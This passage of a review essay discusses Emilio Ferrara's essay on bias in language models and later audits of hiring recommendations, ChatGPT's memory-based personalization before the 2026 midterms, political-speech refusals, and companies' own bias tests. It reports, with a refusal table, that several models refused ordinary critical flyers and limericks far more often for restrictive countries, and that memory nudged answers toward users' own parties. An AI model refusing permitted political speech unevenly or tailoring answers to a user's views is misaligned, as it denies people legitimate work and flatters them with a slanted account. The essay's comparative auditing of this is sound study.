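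Taking an implicit association test before screening the résumés, instead of afterwards, may have made participants' choices less stereotyped. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Those who took it first followed stereotypes less, by about 13 percentage points. But the order of the tasks had a significant effect only in combination with the status of the job, and none of the direct comparisons between groups was significant. The trend is worth testing again, but it is too weak to justify an employer buying a training course.

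Participants probably followed the recommendations more readily than they would at work, because they were not professional recruiters, they had little time, and the researchers hid the purpose of the study. The researchers also had to discard about a third of the trials, partly because of an error in the recommendations shown. Still, the recommendations had such a large effect that these problems are unlikely to account for all of it.

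Evidence from actual recruiting is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a working recruitment platform: recruiters searching a CV database, an AI matching candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and results were fairer when people deliberated more. Kaya works for Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company, so he has a stake in the subject. The study is also limited to gender, and because it observed real practice, the jobs that got more human attention may differ in other ways.

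The two studies can both be right. Recruiters who search for themselves form their own view of the candidates, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants saw the AI's choices alongside the résumés. If that explains the difference, forming a judgment before seeing the system's answer matters more than being able to overrule it.

### What ChatGPT remembers about a voter

Ferrara suggests that users could reduce bias by adjusting a model to their own preferences. Chatbots now do much of this adjusting automatically. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, measured the effect of this personalization just before the 2026 midterm elections. The study recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension used each participant's account to ask ChatGPT about the candidates, the administration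 and how to vote. It asked every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

The researchers asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, to measure how much ChatGPT's answers vary anyway. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to 3 (favouring the Republican side) without knowing whether memory was on. A personalized answer differed from an unpersonalized one by 0.12 standard deviations more than two unpersonalized answers differed from each other, or about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

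The effects are small and the results preliminary. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, and the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. The comparison may also miss some of the personalization, because the model often still has access to a user's name and rough location when memory is off.

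The direction of the result is still awkward for Ferrara, because he lists confirmation bias among the faults of language models and personalization produced a mild form of it in the audit. The audit did not test the user-set controls he had in mind, but many users would presumably set them to match their own views.

### Other governments' speech rules

Ferrara lists company policies among the causes of bias. Some of those policies may reflect the wishes of governments, and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, looked for signs of this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). Researchers put seven requests to ten models from six companies, including Meta. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish criticism of the authorities, and the other five (Chile,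 Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) do not. The researchers asked in English, from Australia, and collected 13,524 answers.

On average, the models refused requests for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick 14 per cent of the time for the permissive places and 34 per cent for the restrictive ones, but there were large differences between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
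|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and in one refusal it ruled out "any other political leader". Yet it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, which does not apply in Australia. The Board points out that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the real cause.

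Taiwan does not fit the pattern. It has strong protections for speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about it, against 7.5 per cent for the other permissive places. A model that simply followed local law would not do this. Perhaps the models treat some places as generally sensitive. (The Board's table of refusals about Taiwan appears to have some labels mixed up. It gives Gemini 3 Flash refusals that the text says it never made, and the numbers fit the text if the Gemini and DeepSeek rows trade places.)

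The Board could not determine whether the pattern came from training data, later training or deliberate restrictions. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that China requires its companies to restrict politically sensitive content. That can't fully account for the pattern, because models from Google and Meta showed gaps about as large as DeepSeek's. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to say that people should support the permissive governments, so the pattern was not simply approval of repressive ones. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, but often because of the danger to the protester.

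Waight and colleagues audited commercial models by comparing their answers to the same questions in different languages, and found something closer to favouritism. Nine people compared answers about China in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language favoured the regime more where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

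These audits are correlational, and language varies along with many other factors. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's region of origin affects its training data, languages and moderation rules all at once. The pretraining experiment on Llama makes the training data a likely cause of the slant in Chinese, but it does less to explain why models refuse requests in English.

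### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. OpenAI reported that its models were close to objective on neutral questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, where they gave personal opinions, covered one side more fully or echoed the user's heated language. It also reported 30 per cent less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. It estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias.

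OpenAI's estimate and the Princeton audit can both be right because they measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the share of answers with visible signs of bias. The Princeton researchers measured an average shift of about a tenth of a point, which could be spread over many answers without making any one of them look biased.

Anthropic's "Paired Prompts" test checks whether a model treats opposing political requests on the same topic differently, and Anthropic has reported results for each of its models since February 2025. In the November 2025 version, Claude graded the answers, and GPT-5 graded 250 of the prompts as a check. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The score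 therefore depends partly on which model grades the answers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have an obvious interest in good results.

Users see more bias in the models than OpenAI's estimate suggests. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. More users trusted a model's answers when it was prompted to be more neutral. Such prompts may not make answers more accurate, though. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on real differences between groups, telling models to be unbiased usually made their answers worse.

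### Comparing answers

Researchers found most of the bias in these studies only by comparing answers that should have matched. A model's refusal to write a flyer against the king of Thailand looks like ordinary caution unless one knows that the same model will write one against King Charles. Ferrara recommends regular audits in which developers check a model's outputs against set criteria. Audits that judge answers one at a time will miss much of this bias, so auditors need to vary the dialect, language, country or user and keep everything else the same.

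None of these studies measured whether debiasing algorithms, diverse teams or openness about data make a language model less biased, or whether developers who apply fairness metrics end up with fairer models. OpenAI's 30 per cent improvement is the closest to a successful remedy, but it compares whole generations of models, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

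## How the essay has been cited and used

Online citation counts for Ferrara's essay differ widely. *Awesome LLM Papers*, an online reading list, showed 50 citations in December 2025 but gave no source. A website that summarizes research papers showed 204 in April 2026. The essay is unlikely to have gained 154 citations in four months after gaining 50 in two years, so the two sites probably counted differently.

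One likely reason the citation counts differ is that the essay exists in at least three places: arXiv, *First Monday* and SSRN, another preprint server. A database that treats these as separate works divides the citations among them, while one that merges them shows a higher total. Rankless' *Emilio Ferrara*, a profile page built on the open database OpenAlex, lists other reasons such counts can be wrong, including incomplete records, differences in journal coverage, and delays in updating. The profile credits Ferrara with about 9,100 citations across 174 papers, so even the higher count for this essay would be a small share of his total.

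An Altmetric page that lists Ferrara's essay showed a still lower figure, 20 citing publications, in May 2024, but the page is most likely for an older article, with Ferrara's essay among the 20 works that cite it. Two of the 20 date from 2022, before the essay existed.

### A borrowed definition

The clearest example of the essay's use by others is Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*. They gave reasoning puzzles to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian, and compared 1,521 answers from the models with 507 from people. They looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes, and the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Psychologists have long studied both in humans.

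The paper's background section takes its definition of bias and most of its list of types of bias from Ferrara, nearly word for word, and credits him.

| | Ferrara | Grander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| End of the definition | "incorrect assumptions based on learned patterns" | "inaccurate conclusions derived from learned patterns" |
| Cause of demographic bias | Training data that includes too much or too little about some groups | Training data that "represent certain demographic groups" |
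| Effect of temporal bias | Trouble with both current events and history | Trouble with history |
| Confirmation bias | One of six types | Not listed |

The second row is a mistake, because all training data represents certain groups. Ferrara's complaint is that it represents them unevenly. The omission in the last row is stranger, because confirmation bias is one of the study's two subjects. Perhaps they left it out because Ferrara means a slant that the model picks up from its training text, whereas they wanted to know whether the model itself reasons badly.

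Ferrara's definition doesn't suit their experiment very well either. A model that misjudges how common a word is has not favoured a group or repeated a stereotype. Only the end of the definition, about wrong assumptions based on learned patterns, could cover this mistake. Changing "assumptions" to "conclusions" makes it fit a little better. They rely on the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for cognitive bias itself, so they could have run the same study without Ferrara's definition.

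Some of their results also fit poorly with the account of linguistic bias they took from Ferrara, in which models do best in English and a few other dominant languages. On one test of word frequency, ChatGPT was right 58.6 per cent of the time in English and 94.3 per cent in Russian. Claude scored 72.4 per cent in both English and Hebrew, a language with about 9 million speakers, but only 43.4 per cent in Russian. The test is a single puzzle that may not be equally hard in all three languages, so these results hardly refute Ferrara, but they do suggest that the amount of training text in a language is a poor guide to how well a model will reason in it.

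Citing a review also hides how old the evidence is. Grander and colleagues cite Ferrara for the claim that language models reinforce cultural prejudices. Ferrara in turn cites a 2019 paper on gender bias in an earlier kind of language model, a 2020 paper on a general method for testing language software, and a 2020 critical survey by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues. All three predate ChatGPT. The claim may well be true of current chatbots, but these citations don't lead to a test of one.

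### Claims the essay can't support

Grander and colleagues don't cite the essay as evidence that ChatGPT is biased or as an argument that it should be, though its title might suggest either use. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* (2024) also keeps reviews and measurements separate. It cites a work by Ferrara, either this essay or another of his papers, as one of five sources for the point that bias can come from a model's learning process as well as its data. For measurements, it cites Deshpande and colleagues, who got up to six times as many toxic responses from ChatGPT by assigning it different personas, and Rozado, who gave it political orientation tests.

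That is too few papers to show how the rest use the essay, and its wording makes it easy to cite incorrectly. Ferrara describes possible harm from biased models in hiring, lending, content moderation, healthcare and education, but in nearly every sentence there he writes that a model "may" or "could" do something. Citing those pages as proof that chatbots have treated job applicants unfairly would mistake a warning for evidence. He also writes early on that models "inevitably absorb" the biases in their data, a much stronger claim than he makes in his later discussion of how hard bias is to remove. Quoting only the early sentence would make him sound more certain than he is.

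His introduction might also mislead someone looking for a defence of bias. He promises to explore whether models should be "biased or unbiased" and to weigh the risks of both, but then argues for reducing bias. Waters and Honenberger, who think some biases are good, worry that people will dismiss warnings about harmful ones because "bias, after all, is inevitable and often good". Citing Ferrara to dismiss such warnings would mean ignoring most of his essay.

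Ferrara recommends debiasing algorithms with too little caution and doesn't mention two of their risks. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), which cites the essay and two of his other papers, argues that reducing one bias in a language model can make others worse. Waters and Honenberger give a similar warning and add that such repairs can also make a system less accurate. A developer who followed Ferrara's advice and then tested only for the bias the algorithm was meant to reduce could easily miss either problem.

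### Why authors might want his definition

Authors may cite the essay partly because it defines bias in words at all. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI from the past ten years. They found that 155 gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one. Blodgett and colleagues had complained of much the same thing in 2020, after reading 146 papers on language technology, and had urged researchers to say what they meant. More than half of the papers without a definition appeared in the five years before Ghosh and Wilson's review. (Their abstract gives 94 of 155 and their introduction 74 of 136, so the exact share is uncertain.)

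The link between this shortage and the essay's citations is an inference, and those 155 papers count against it. They were published at leading computer science venues without a verbal definition, so the researchers evidently felt no need to borrow one. Ferrara's definition is probably more useful to people from other fields who need a paragraph of background, such as Grander and colleagues, who work in departments of industrial engineering and technology management. His list of types of bias may help for the same reason. Of the papers that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 151 studied gender bias, whereas Ferrara's list also covers language, politics and the age of the training text.

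### Bias and harm

Ghosh and Wilson object to using "bias" and "harm" as if they meant the same thing. "Bias" comes from an Old French word for a slant and entered English through the game of bowls, where uneven weighting makes a ball curve. In their view, a biased model leans towards an opinion, as everyone does, and nobody can remove all such leanings from a dataset or a model. Harm is what happens to people as a result. It may be allocative, as when someone loses a job or a loan because of who they are, or representational, as when a model depicts a group unfairly.

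Ferrara's definition of bias includes both a distortion and its results, such as favouring certain groups and perpetuating stereotypes. Favouring certain groups can be an allocative harm, and perpetuating stereotypes is a representational one. Because the definition includes these results, he has no word for a leaning that has not hurt anyone. He needs one when he argues that a small bias can do great harm and a large one very little, since that claim makes sense only if one can measure bias and harm separately.

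Linguistic bias fits Ferrara's definition badly. The distinction would help here too, because Ghosh and Wilson count worse service for some groups as a harm.

Their comparison with opinions is also limited, because it does not apply to factual errors. A model's claim that no woman has won the Nobel Prize in Physics, for example, would be false, and a developer could correct it. Ferrara is right to include factual distortions in his definition, and the fact that everyone has opinions is no reason to tolerate such distortions.

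### Ferrara's other papers on bias

Ferrara has continued to work on the subject. His Tech Policy Press author profile, online in August 2026, lists bias and safety in large language models among his research interests but does not give his current view on whether some bias is unavoidable. He treats the essay's themes more fully in two papers that he first posted in 2023.

The first, *Fairness and Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, is a survey that he posted in April 2023, the same month as the essay's first draft. It covers AI in general and, unlike the essay, defines bias as "systematic error in decision-making processes that results in unfair outcomes". A chatbot that writes a stereotyped story might not be biased under this definition, because it has made no decision about anyone, though the essay's definition clearly includes the story.

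Waters and Honenberger, who misspell Ferrara's name as "Ferraro", quote the survey's definition as an example of the common assumption that all AI bias is unfair. Their criticism is justified for the survey but less so for the essay, whose definition does not mention unfairness. Citing "Ferrara 2023" for a definition is therefore ambiguous unless the paper is specified. Grander and colleagues cite the essay for its definition and the survey for how data collection, algorithm design and human interpretation can introduce bias.

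The other paper, *The Butterfly Effect in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, takes its title from chaos theory, in which a tiny change at the start can completely alter how a complex system later behaves. Ferrara applies this idea to bias in AI systems, where a slight skew in the data or a small change during training might lead to very unequal results. He posted the paper in July 2023, months before the final version of the essay, so he probably worked out the idea there and then added the short passage on non-linearity to the essay. The paper later appeared in *Machine Learning with Applications*.
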